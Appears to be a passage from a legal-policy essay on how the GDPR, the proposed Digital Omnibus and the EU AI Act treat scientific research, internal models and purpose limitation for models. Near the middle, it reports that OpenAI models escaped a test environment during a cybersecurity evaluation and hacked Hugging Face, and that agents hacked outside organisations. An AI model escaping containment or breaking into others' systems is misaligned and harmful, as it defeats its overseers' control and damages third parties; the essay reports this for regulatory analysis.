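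The company would struggle with the others. None of its users agreed to take part in a study. Outsiders can test the finished model, but they cannot check the company's conclusions about training without knowing the training data, which the company will probably want to keep secret. The Board's allowance for trade secrets concerns the sharing of results and probably does not cover hiding the data and methods. If managers set the research questions to suit a launch date and decide what staff may publish, the work is not independent in the Board's sense. A better assistant may improve people's wellbeing, as the company will say, but its work adds to general knowledge only if it tells people what it has learned.

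The university consortium would probably meet all six factors if its ethics boards reviewed the project. It has a research question, its researchers are qualified, and it publishes its findings.

A developer could fairly complain that these factors describe a university department. Few employers let their staff choose every question they work on, and much AI research takes place inside companies. The Board has partly met this complaint by accepting that start-ups and drug companies can qualify, and it quotes a European charter which recognises that management, budgets and intellectual property can limit researchers' freedom. CIPL (2026), a think tank supported by companies, welcomed the guidelines in its consultation response, saying they contribute to legal certainty for both commercial and academic researchers. The factors are restrictive mainly for a company that wants to keep its methods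 secret and still receive the GDPR's benefits for science.

### One run with two purposes

The presumption lets an organisation move data from any earlier purpose into research without the compatibility test, but the organisation must carry out the test before using research data for something else. The presumption also covers transfers, so if a social network gives its users' posts to the consortium for research, neither has to carry out the test, though both still need a legal basis. Britain's copyright exception, by contrast, forbids researchers from passing their copies to each other.

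This arrangement suits fields where people can separate research from its commercial use. A hospital can use a patient's records for a study and, separately, for billing, but a company training a general-purpose model may get a scientific finding and a product from the same computation. Although the Board accepts that an organisation can collect data for several purposes at once, including research, the presumption does not extend to the purpose of making a product.

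The guidelines do not settle how the presumption applies to a training run that serves both research and a planned product. If the planned product requires the company to carry out the compatibility test for the whole run, the presumption works like a sole-purpose test and few commercial developers can use it. If the research aim is enough for the presumption to cover the whole run, a developer can avoid the test by attaching a study to a product launch.

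Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets organisations keep personal data for longer than the original purpose requires if they will process it "solely" for research, archiving or statistics. The rule on compatibility does not contain that word. A company with mixed aims may therefore be able to argue that its training is compatible, but it cannot keep the posts for years under Article 5(1)(e) and also use them for its next product.

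One of the Board's examples involves building a product as part of research. A research institute collects social media posts to study how people write a dialect. It later wants to use the posts to build an app that helps people spell the dialect, and to study how users' writing improves. The Board treats the app as part of a second research project, so the presumption applies. A chatbot developer might argue that it also releases its model to study how people use it, but the developer would sell the chatbot anyway, whereas the institute builds the app to carry out the study. A regulator could usefully ask whether the product would exist without the research.

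Even a strict regulator would have difficulty with what happens after training. If the consortium's weights still reveal personal data, the chatbot company is using research data for a new purpose, and someone has to assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. No such assessment is required if the weights are anonymous. The six factors therefore reduce the risk of data laundering only by limiting who can claim to be doing research.

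The Board is stricter about datasets. Someone who maintains personal data for other people's research can also claim to be acting for research, but the Board expects access to be "typically" limited to projects in certain fields. In its example, an education agency lets qualified researchers use pupils' data if they submit a detailed plan and publish their results. The researchers work in a secure environment and cannot download personal data from it.

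LAION did almost the opposite by making its dataset openly available, and the Hamburg judges treated that openness as evidence of a research purpose. Under the Board's approach, the lack of conditions on access would count against a dataset that contains personal data. A consortium that gave all qualified researchers access to such a dataset on equal terms could satisfy both copyright and data protection law. If it put the dataset online for anyone, it would have a strong case under copyright law but a weak one under data protection law.

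### The duties that remain

Even genuine researchers need a legal basis for using personal data. An organisation that relied on legitimate interest can often do so again, and research carries significant weight when a regulator balances that interest against people's rights. If people originally consented to something else, the organisation must ask for consent again or find another basis.

The scientific research label does not lift the ban on using sensitive data. The brother did not publish the information about his knee operation himself, so a researcher could use it only with his explicit consent or under an EU or national law that allows it. Researchers can ask two hundred patients for consent, but a developer cannot ask everyone who appears in a billion posts, and may not even know which posts mention an illness.

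Researchers must also use anonymous data if it is good enough for the study, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. The consortium would have to explain why it needs recognisable faces to study how models connect images with text. It could keep the images for later projects within a defined area of research, but not for unspecified research. It would also have to tell people about the processing and record which university is responsible for what.

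Some of the special rules for research weaken the rights of the people whose data is used. An organisation can refuse to erase data if erasing it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It can also reject an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest, and the Board thinks this can include a company's legitimate interest when that coincides with the public interest. If Meta's training had counted as research, the company might have been able to reject the objections on which the Cologne court partly relied.

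### The Commission's definition

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as Article 4(38). Wyber, of Knowledge Rights 21, a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, quotes the text in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026). The definition covers "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development and demonstration. The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its area, but it may also serve a commercial interest.

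The definition is partly circular, because it begins with "any research". The requirements that follow correspond to the second, fifth and sixth of the Board's factors. The definition omits a methodical approach, verifiable results and independence, and the last two were the hardest for the commercial developer to meet. The same company could argue that its model applies existing knowledge in a novel way and that a capable assistant benefits society. It would still have to show that it followed ethical standards, but it would not have to publish anything.

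The package would also make clear that organisations can automatically treat further processing for research as compatible with the original purpose, according to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. Under this rule and a wide definition of research, Meta could have trained on its users' old posts without writing a compatibility assessment, if it could describe the training as research. Data protection authorities supported the change in general, but their joint opinion of February 2026 recommended a clearer definition, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm.

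Another EU law, the Data Governance Act of 2022, draws the line quite differently. It deals with the reuse of protected data held by public bodies. Its preamble counts work as scientific research regardless of who organises or funds it, unless a company conducts it to develop or improve products or services. This would exclude the commercial developer's training run, whatever its engineers' qualifications, and include the consortium's.

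The exception is clear, but it would exclude too much if applied to the GDPR. The drug company in the Board's example is also developing a product, and few people would deny that its clinical trial is science. The exception may also exclude too little, since a company could pay a university to train the model and then use the weights.

The Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move much of its content into the Data Act. The Commission proposed a definition of scientific research there that differs from the one for the GDPR. EARE (2026), an alliance that campaigns for research access to data, wants the two aligned. Knowledge Rights 21 also wants a single definition and prefers the GDPR version, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*. If both definitions survived, a company's work with the same data and model could count as scientific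 research under one EU law but not the other.

### Rival definitions in Parliament

Two European Parliament committees share responsibility for the proposal. Their lead negotiators, Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, left the Commission's definition largely intact in their joint draft report of June 2026. According to Wyber, they have since proposed opposing definitions.

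Salla follows the OECD's approach to research and development. The OECD's manual, which governments use to measure research spending, counts developing new products as research and development if the work is novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Applied to AI, these criteria could separate an experimental training run from a routine one, regardless of who pays for it. But a company could sell the model from either kind of run.

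Kaljurand deletes the sentence about commercial interests and limits the definition of research to autonomous work in the public interest. The commercial developer would have great difficulty meeting that definition, and the drug company might too, although a trial for a rare disease serves the public as well as the shareholders. Deleting the sentence would not by itself prohibit a commercial motive, so courts would have to decide whether Parliament meant to prohibit it.

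Other members want the law to mention AI explicitly. Some propose confirming that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research if the work meets the general conditions. This would establish that training can qualify, but developers would still have to show that a particular training run does. Members from the far left and the far right propose that the development, training or optimisation of AI should never count as scientific research.

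A total exclusion would be easy to apply, and it would stop commercial developers from calling their products research. It would also exclude the consortium, which trains a model to find out how models learn, and a cancer researcher who trains a small program to recognise tumours. Wyber points out that it would fit badly with the Commission's campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe. The proposal treats a technique as if it were a purpose. General-purpose models are a difficult case because people use them for so many things, but most of the AI that scientists train for their own studies has one use.

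A third group wants to delete the definition because it fears the definition would give more organisations access to lighter obligations. Wyber considers the worry legitimate but thinks that deletion would leave regulators and courts to draw the boundary case by case, and researchers already complain about that uncertainty. If the Board finalises its guidelines, they would reduce the uncertainty but would not bind the courts.

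### How the definition returned in the Council

The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, first dropped the definition and then restored it in a stricter form. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the first compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because several changes, including the one on scientific research, appeared to be gone. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi called the Commission's definition an "attempt to expand" the concept and warned that other risks remained.

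The definition returned on 17 April, two days after the Board adopted its guidelines. The presidency wrote in an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that several governments had asked for a common definition and that it had drawn on the guidelines. The new version was "principle-based" and included the three elements the Commission had left out: independence, a methodical approach, and transparent and verifiable results. The presidency also wanted to state explicitly that reuse for research needs no additional compatibility test.

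The draft mandate of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explained these principles in its preamble. Public bodies and private companies could both conduct scientific research if they did so autonomously and without undue pressure. An organisation had to justify calling an activity scientific research case by case, based on the activity's "objective characteristics". A company therefore could not rely on how it described its motives, much as American courts look at what a copier did. The preamble also allowed people to use research results for private or commercial purposes.

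The Council's June draft was also more cautious about legitimate interest. The Commission's preamble had stated that research pursues one, while the June draft said only that it may, and required the organisation to meet the remaining conditions.

Governments did not adopt the draft that month. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time. Governments agreed on a mandate on 21 October. The mandate also contains a clause on legitimate interest for AI, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), although the presidency had proposed in April to drop it as unnecessary. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the journalist Tomas Rudl described the overall result as more AI training and less data protection.

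The definition appears to have remained in the Digital Omnibus through the summer. On 27 November Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate and asked for further changes to the definition. The association, which represents organisations that fund and conduct research, wants the law to define research by the nature of the activity and its methods, regardless of any expected application. It also wants the definition to include basic and exploratory work and studies that check whether earlier results can be reproduced. Otherwise, a study that only repeats an earlier experiment could appear to add nothing new.

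The mandate is only a negotiating position, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, which now looks impossible for the Digital Omnibus.

### Does a wider definition rescue the exemption?

Supporters of a wide definition are right that commercial status is a poor test. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, argues that the law should define research "by its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge" rather than by who does it. A rule limited to universities would exclude commercial drug trials and a start-up's study of bias, and companies could get around it by paying a university. But this argument assumes that the data is used only for the study.

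The Council's distinction between doing research and applying its outcome works well for a drug trial. The company uses patients' data to find out whether the drug works, not to make the drug, so the outcome is knowledge about a product. A developer makes a general-purpose model out of the data it trains on, so the outcome of a training run is usually the product itself. Permission to use that outcome commercially is then nearly the same as permission to reuse the posts in the training data commercially.

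A definition as wide as the Commission's would therefore do more to remove the exemption's limit than to preserve the exemption. Researchers already have the presumption, and the guidelines give them a reasonably secure way to claim it. A wider definition would mainly benefit developers that cannot meet the Board's factors, by exempting them from the test of whether people could have expected the new use.

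Defining research by its method alone would not solve this either, because engineers at a large developer also work methodically. Independence and openness are more useful criteria, since a product team would have to change how it works to meet them. If a company had to let its researchers publish their methods and findings, and let outsiders check them, the public would at least gain some knowledge in return for the data. The Council's version comes closest to this among the texts now under discussion, but it also allows for trade secrets, and a generous reading of that allowance could undo much of the requirement.

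The mixed training run would remain a problem even under the Council's principles. One answer is to apply the presumption only to experiments whose models the developer does not release as products, and to require the ordinary test for the run that produces the commercial model. This would work for companies that train many small models before a large one, but it would be harder on the consortium, which trains only one model and gives it away.

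The choice of definition also matters outside data protection. According to Wyber, no EU law currently defines research in its operative articles, and the Commission is consulting on a harmonised copyright exception for research that would need a definition. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*, a post on a legal blog, expects the GDPR's definition to guide courts on questions such as whether LAION's work was research. A reference to "technological development" in that definition would make it easier to argue that it was. Commercial developers still could not use the existing research exception, which is reserved for certain institutions. But if the new exception dropped that restriction and borrowed the Commission's definition, a company that used a photograph of someone could claim to be doing research under both copyright and data protection law.

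## The EU AI Act: models made for the sole purpose of research

The GDPR relaxes some rules for scientific research but still applies to it, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts certain research models entirely. The Act mainly regulates "providers", the organisations that develop AI and supply it or use it under their own name. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Providers must document these models, respect copyright opt-outs and summarise the training content. Stricter rules for "high-risk" AI, such as hiring tools and medical devices, take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

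Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model, and its output, if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which its developer "specifically developed" it and put it into service. If a model meets this test, its developer has no duties under the Act for that model.

### The wording of Article 2(6)

"Specifically developed" refers to the reason for making the model. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, takes it to mean that the developer must have built the model for research from the start. On this reading, a chemist who plans experiments with ChatGPT is not using an exempt system. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps other AI systems within the Act even if people use them for research. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, help courts interpret the Act but do not bind them.

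The same words could hinder people who study harmful AI. The Act bans some practices, such as certain manipulative techniques. A laboratory that builds a manipulative system to study its effects can argue that the exemption applies. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) points out that a laboratory testing a banned system built by someone else may not have that argument, because the maker did not develop the system for research.

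Under the AI Act, providers put a system into service when they supply it directly to its first user, or begin using it themselves, for its intended purpose in the EU. They place it on the market when they first supply it there in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service. Wernick and Meding conclude that the exemption covers a system that a university uses itself or hands to a research partner, but not one that it publishes.

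The word "and" means that the developer must have the research purpose both when it makes the model and when it puts the model into service. A company that builds a model for a product and later keeps it for experiments does not qualify. Recital 109 is broader because it exempts people who develop *or* use models for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that a recital cannot override an article.

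The words "sole purpose" exclude models also made for another purpose, and similar words in Britain's section 29A also rule out a second purpose. The Act does not define "scientific research and development", but recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. A company testing a new chatbot feature might be doing scientific research under the GDPR but would probably be doing product-oriented research under the AI Act.

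The exemption's reference to output matters because the Act also covers AI that runs abroad if people use its output in the EU. A Canadian university can therefore send an exempt system's results to colleagues in Paris without becoming subject to the Act.

### Work before a release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not require a research purpose, so a company training its next commercial chatbot benefits as much as a university. Pistillo thinks it is unclear whether the exclusion covers every step from planning to fine-tuning. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tries out a hiring tool on actual applicants, for example, needs either a testing plan that meets the Act's conditions or a place in a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme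 for testing AI under official supervision.

Similarly, the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 narrows this to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, but the article does not contain the word "sole". If a company's lawyers draft contracts with an unreleased model while its engineers are still experimenting with it, the model might escape the definition under the article but not under the recital.

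Both provisions depend mostly on timing, which makes them easier to apply to a general-purpose model than Article 2(6). A regulator can check whether a company has released a model without working out what the company intended to do with it. But researchers lose both exclusions once a model is released, whatever the reason for the release.

### Publishing the consortium's weights

Suppose the universities' model is broad enough to count as general-purpose under the Act. During training, the consortium can rely on Article 2(8). Once it starts using the finished model for its study, it has arguably put an AI system into service for its own use, which would end that exclusion. Article 2(6) then applies, because the universities developed the model for research and use it for nothing else. The consortium can also give the model directly to another university for the same research.

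It is disputed whether the exemption still applies once the weights are published for everyone. The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, that it probably does not. In the passage Pistillo quotes, they doubt that any public release has research as its "sole purpose". The universities in the consortium know that companies will download the weights, which supports this view.

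Wernick and Meding reach a similar result by distinguishing putting a system into service from placing it on the market. Major machine-learning conferences such as ICML, where they presented their paper, encourage authors to publish models and code so that others can check the results, but ICML's ethics rules also require compliance with the AI Act. A doctoral student who publishes a model and its code may therefore take on duties written for companies like Google. For industry researchers, publishing a model early could also bring the rest of the project under the Act before there is a product.

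Wernick and Meding also consider whether uploading a model is part of research. They cite a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation that aims to contribute to knowledge, and observe that researchers can investigate without uploading anything. This argument is weak because an experiment that nobody can check contributes less to knowledge, and the EDPB treats verifiable results as a sign of scientific research. But other scientists can check a model without the universities releasing it to the public.

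The stronger objection to their conclusion is that universities uploading a model for free may not be engaged in "commercial activity", in which case they have not placed it on the market. The Commission's Blue Guide, a manual on EU product law, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Officials judge this case by case, considering how regularly somebody supplies a product and with what intentions. Non-profit bodies can be commercial, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists usually are not.

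Wernick and Meding want a broader definition that includes professional activity. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights and regulates public authorities, which a narrow definition would exclude. This overstates the danger, because a police force that builds a system for its own officers puts it into service, which requires no commercial activity. The narrow definition would mainly exempt people who give AI away outside any business. Law professor Michèle Finck, whose work Wernick and Meding cite, considers commercial activity especially hard to assess when different kinds of organisation collaborate. If the chatbot company were a paying member of the consortium, the release would look much more commercial.

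If the release does count, the consortium becomes a provider, but because it publishes under an open-source licence, it would not have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model were powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". It would still need a summary of the training content and a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. But under the EU's copyright exception for research, opt-outs do not bind the universities, so they could argue that their policy need not exclude images they were already entitled to copy.

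### Ways to stay within the exemption

The consortium could label the model as only for research and write this into the licence. The Act partly supports this, because a system's "intended purpose" depends on what its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. However, under the Commission's guidelines, a model with such a licence does not qualify as open source, so the consortium would not get the open-source relief if its claim to the research exemption failed. Wernick and Meding are unsure how much protection a label or licence gives, and outsiders who download the weights can ignore both.

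They also suggest publishing a model without an interface or other software, because the high-risk rules apply to systems. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that the Act imposes no direct duties on models that serve only specific purposes. Publishing the model alone would therefore help someone with a narrow model for sorting job applications, but not the consortium, because the duties for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself.

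Giving the weights only to research groups that ask for them would be safer. This comes close to supplying a system directly to its first users, and it resembles the controlled access that the EDPB expects for research datasets containing personal data. The universities would lose some of the benefits of publication, since students without an institution or start-ups with good ideas might not get access. The Hamburg court treated LAION's free publication as evidence of a research purpose, whereas free publication may end the exemption under the AI Act. The two results are compatible because German copyright law does not require research to be the only purpose.

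The publication question still has no official answer. When the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in late 2025, it recognised the need for guidelines on the research exemptions, mainly with medical AI in mind, but it had apparently not published any by early December 2026. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the exemptions work in practice. Wernick and Meding, citing Finck, call the exemption precarious in practice. They want the EU to either revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. They think universities are unlikely to face enforcement, but expect cautious legal departments to discourage publication anyway.

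### The hospital and the chatbot company

If a hospital downloads a general-purpose model's weights and builds a system to study medical scans, it has developed that system for research, even if the model has many other uses. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks the "or" may allow a research system to qualify for the exemption separately from its model, though he notes that another part of the same commentary takes a different view. His reading is more practical, because many research teams now build on commercial general-purpose models and few could train their own. The model's maker would keep its duties, while the hospital's experimental system would be exempt.

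If doctors later use the system to diagnose patients, the research exemption no longer applies because the hospital has changed the system's purpose. The system would probably be high-risk as a medical device. The Act transfers the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so the hospital would be responsible rather than the consortium. The Act does not make the earlier study unlawful. The difficult period is between the study and clinical use, when the hospital tries the system on real patients, because Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing.

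As the provider of its own product, the chatbot company has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Its sales do not change the consortium's position, which depends on how and why the universities developed and released the model. If the company had ordered the model, research would never have been the sole purpose. If the universities put their own model into a chatbot and sold subscriptions, they would count under recital 97 as having placed the model on the market, and they would have duties for both the model and the chatbot.

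### Research models that stay inside a company

A company may use a model for months without releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release, and the evaluator METR reported in May 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. Companies use these internal models partly to develop the next generation, and they could describe that work as research.

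Pistillo examines whether the Act covers AI that a company uses only internally. A company that starts using its own AI system in the EU puts it into service, so the system appears to be covered. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, which seems to leave out a model that never leaves the company. But under recital 97, a company that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Most useful internal models will be part of a system, because a model needs tools and access to files before it can do much research.

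Under Recital 97, the duties also do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps accountants file receipts might qualify, but one that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot probably would not. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models even list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

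A company may therefore have to rely on Article 2(6). Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law to separate scientific from product-oriented research. That law treats work as scientific if it uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and as product-oriented if it scales up production or develops a product. Applied to AI, the test would consider both the scale of the work and its aim.

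Pistillo's examples of scientific work include "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour safely. He also includes research into how models work internally. OpenAI, for instance, trained a small model with most of its weights forced to zero, which made its computations easier to follow. Work on using chips more efficiently or repairing weaknesses in current systems would be product-oriented.

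He recognises that neither criterion is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but nobody thinks of particle physics as product development. A project's aim can also be hard to identify, because a new learning method may begin as a theoretical idea and become the basis of a company's next model. An engineer who discovers why a model gives false answers has learned something both about AI and about how to improve a product. A regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by asking what the company does with the experimental model itself. If the company uses it only for experiments and then shelves it, it is reasonable to treat the model as exempt, even if the findings later improve a product.

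In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident but may not require reports of future ones.

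The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. A company could argue that an internal evaluation is testing before release, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. The exclusion does not apply to real-world testing, but that exception seems to have been written for planned tests, not for a model that escapes from one.

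The companies' research purpose did not protect Hugging Face. The chemicals law's requirement that research take place under "controlled conditions" is more relevant to this kind of harm than the motive for the experiment. A similar rule for AI would require a company to keep an experimental model contained, and an inspector could check the security measures without deciding whether the work was science.

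### Calling a product research

Companies also have financial reasons to describe products as research. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. They study "avoision", conduct that complies with the wording of a law but defeats its intent. A firm might claim the research exemption for a model that gives it a commercial advantage while keeping the important details secret. This resembles data laundering, except that the firm avoids safety duties rather than copyright restrictions.

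One of their historical parallels is whaling. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. The court examined whether the programme's design, including the number of whales killed, was reasonable for its stated scientific aims, so it did not have to determine officials' private motives. Selling the whale meat did not by itself disqualify the programme.

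A regulator could examine AI projects in the same way. If a company says it trained a model to study how models represent grammar, the regulator could ask why the study needed a model of that size or a polished chat interface. The AI Act is stricter than the whaling rules because research must be the model's "sole" purpose, so the company would also have to explain any commercial use. Placing the burden of proof on whoever claims the exemption, as the EDPB does in data protection, would help because outsiders rarely know what happens inside a laboratory.

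Wernick and Meding want more freedom to publish research models, but agree that commercial developers should not be able to use it to escape their duties. A rule might achieve both if it protected publication only under terms that limit the model to research, and required the developer to stop selling access to the same model. It would still not stop someone else from putting the published weights in a product. A regulator would then have to rely on that person's own duties as a provider, which do not include documenting a model that somebody else trained.

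### Military systems with civilian uses

Article 2(3) also contains a purpose test. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far as" a ministry, a private contractor or anyone else supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Suppose an army uses the consortium's weights to build a system that recognises vehicles in drone footage. The Act does not apply to that system. After a flood, the army lends it to a civilian rescue agency, which uses it to look for stranded people. Under Recital 24, a military system comes within the Act if somebody uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. The organisation using it for the new purpose has to make sure that it complies, so the rescue agency is responsible, not the army.

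The recital also covers systems that have two purposes from the start. If a manufacturer sells one system to both the army and the police, the manufacturer must comply with the Act, but the army's use remains excluded. If an army uses a commercial chatbot for defence planning, that use is also excluded, but the Act still covers the chatbot's maker.

"Exclusively" therefore has a milder effect in the military exclusion than "sole" has in Article 2(6). A civilian use triggers the Act's duties without ending the exclusion for military use, whereas a second purpose can end a research model's whole exemption. The EU could settle much of the dispute over publication by adopting the military approach for research. The consortium could then publish its weights without losing the exemption for its own study, and anyone who used them for something else would have to comply with the Act.

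But a weakness of that approach is that the rescue agency has to ensure the compliance of a system it did not build, and it may know little about the training data. With a flood approaching, it would probably either use the system without checking or leave it switched off. The hospital and the chatbot company would face a similar problem with the consortium's model, unless the universities had to supply documentation with the weights.

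The military exclusion also has a different justification from the research exemption. National security remains the responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, so Article 2(3) partly reflects the limits of EU power. EU legislators could have regulated university models but chose not to, to avoid burdening science. They can therefore attach conditions to the research exemption more freely than they can regulate an army's use of AI.

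## Purpose limitation for models: a proposal to fix a purpose at training

A company that downloads a model is not bound by the purpose for which it was trained. The company must justify its own use, and it may inherit a problem if the weights contain protected works or personal data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier, both from Germany, proposes that developers be required to state a purpose before training or adapting a model. That purpose would bind everyone who later uses the model, changes it or passes it on, even if the training data were anonymous. The paper was circulated in January 2024, while the EU was finishing the AI Act.

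### The depression model

The proposal's main example is a research group at a public university hospital that wants to diagnose depression and anxiety from speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings. The group anonymises this material and uses it to train a model that retains no information about any individual patient.

An insurance company could then buy the model and run it on calls to its telephone hotline to estimate which applicants are prone to depression. It could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Because the model and the recordings are anonymous, the GDPR restricts neither transfer. The GDPR does apply once the insurer assesses a particular applicant, but the insurer can ask for consent, and applicants who refuse may not get a policy. The paper cites a 2023 press report that UK Biobank, which stores volunteers'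 health data for research, had shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

The example assumes a lot about anonymity. People can recognise a voice, so recordings are hard to anonymise without losing what the model needs. Anonymising the model is easier, because developers can train it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient's data can influence the weights. Federated learning, which the paper also mentions, only keeps the data on separate computers during training and does not by itself make a model anonymous.

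*KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024), a companion paper in German, gives an example from hiring. An employer obtains a model that predicts hepatitis B from people's use of social media and builds it into a larger system that outputs only whether to invite an applicant to an interview. Because the system never displays or stores a diagnosis, a rejected applicant would find it almost impossible to prove that a predicted illness had affected the decision.

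In both examples, the GDPR protects different people during training and during the later assessment. The rejected applicant's data was never in the training set, and the patients have no say in how a company judges someone else. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover both hiring tools and risk assessment for health insurance. They require providers to keep track of the original purpose of any personal data they train on, but do not require the new use to be compatible with that purpose.

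### Protecting people outside the data

Purpose limitation in the GDPR and the version for models both make somebody responsible for passing the purpose on and give authorities a standard for judging later uses. But the GDPR mainly gives people control over information about themselves, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to protect people whose data the developer never had. The hospital's model, for example, can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice its owner has recorded. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that merely possessing such a model gives a company power over other people, so the law should regulate possession and transfer as well as use.

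They also appeal to patients' trust. People who donate recordings to improve psychiatric treatment do not expect to help an insurer turn applicants away, and fewer may volunteer if this happens. In return for the GDPR's concessions to research, the proposal would keep models and anonymised datasets that come out of research within research, which directly addresses the concern about data laundering.

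Legislators could instead forbid insurers to infer mental illness from speech, which would also protect applicants from a model that an insurer had trained for this purpose from the start. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that regulating only the final use comes too late, since a company can hide one model inside another and applicants rarely manage to enforce their rights. Their argument has some force, because a public hospital that wants to sell a model is easier to supervise than an insurer's software. But an insurer that can hide a forbidden use can also hide where a component came from. A ban on the use would probably protect applicants more, although a purpose rule would give the hospital a reason not to sell the model.

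### How the purpose would travel

A developer would start by finding out where its training data came from. It could train a model on a dataset only if it could prove the purpose for which the data was originally collected, and only if the model kept to that purpose. This duty, termed "backward accountability" in the proposal, would apply even if the data were anonymised. The developer would also have to assess how other people might use the finished model, including in ways the developer does not intend.

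If the assessment reveals possible high-risk uses, such as hiring, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database. The authors expect this to happen regularly with very large models and powerful open ones. They suggest that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, could check whether later uses match the registered purpose. They presented the proposal in June 2025 at the Oxford Internet Institute, whose announcement mentions using the AI Act's model database for this.

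Suppose the hospital group declares the purpose "medical care", an example from the proposal. Another clinic could then use the model to support its doctors. The hospital group would breach the rule by selling the model for insurance pricing, and the insurer would breach it by using the model that way, directly or inside a larger system. Training a new model on the recordings for insurance pricing would also be a breach.

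The outcome is less clear if the insurer offers customers an app that listens for early signs of depression and pays for treatment, because the insurer could call this medical care. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that they have not settled how to define purposes, when a developer must declare one, or whether later uses must match it exactly or only be compatible with it. They reject the GDPR's compatibility factors as too vague and prefer the approach of the European Health Data Space, an EU law on reusing health data that was still a draft when they wrote. The draft listed permitted purposes, such as public health monitoring and education, and forbidden ones, such as advertising and decisions to deny people insurance.

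The papers also differ on who chooses the purpose. In the English paper, the developer states it, while in the German paper, a democratically accountable institution decides which purposes are legitimate, and extending a purpose later requires a new review. The authors do not trust powerful companies to set their own limits. Meta's broadly worded terms for business accounts suggest this caution is justified.

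### A model with many purposes

The hospital's model has one job, so its developer can state its purpose. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that registries of medical devices, pesticides and chemicals already require an intended use, but that this is more complicated for AI models. A language model is trained to predict the next word, but people use it to write long texts. The paper suggests that developers could still easily provide a basic description, such as that the model generates text from prompts. This would help an official compile a list of models, but it does not rule out any use of a language model.

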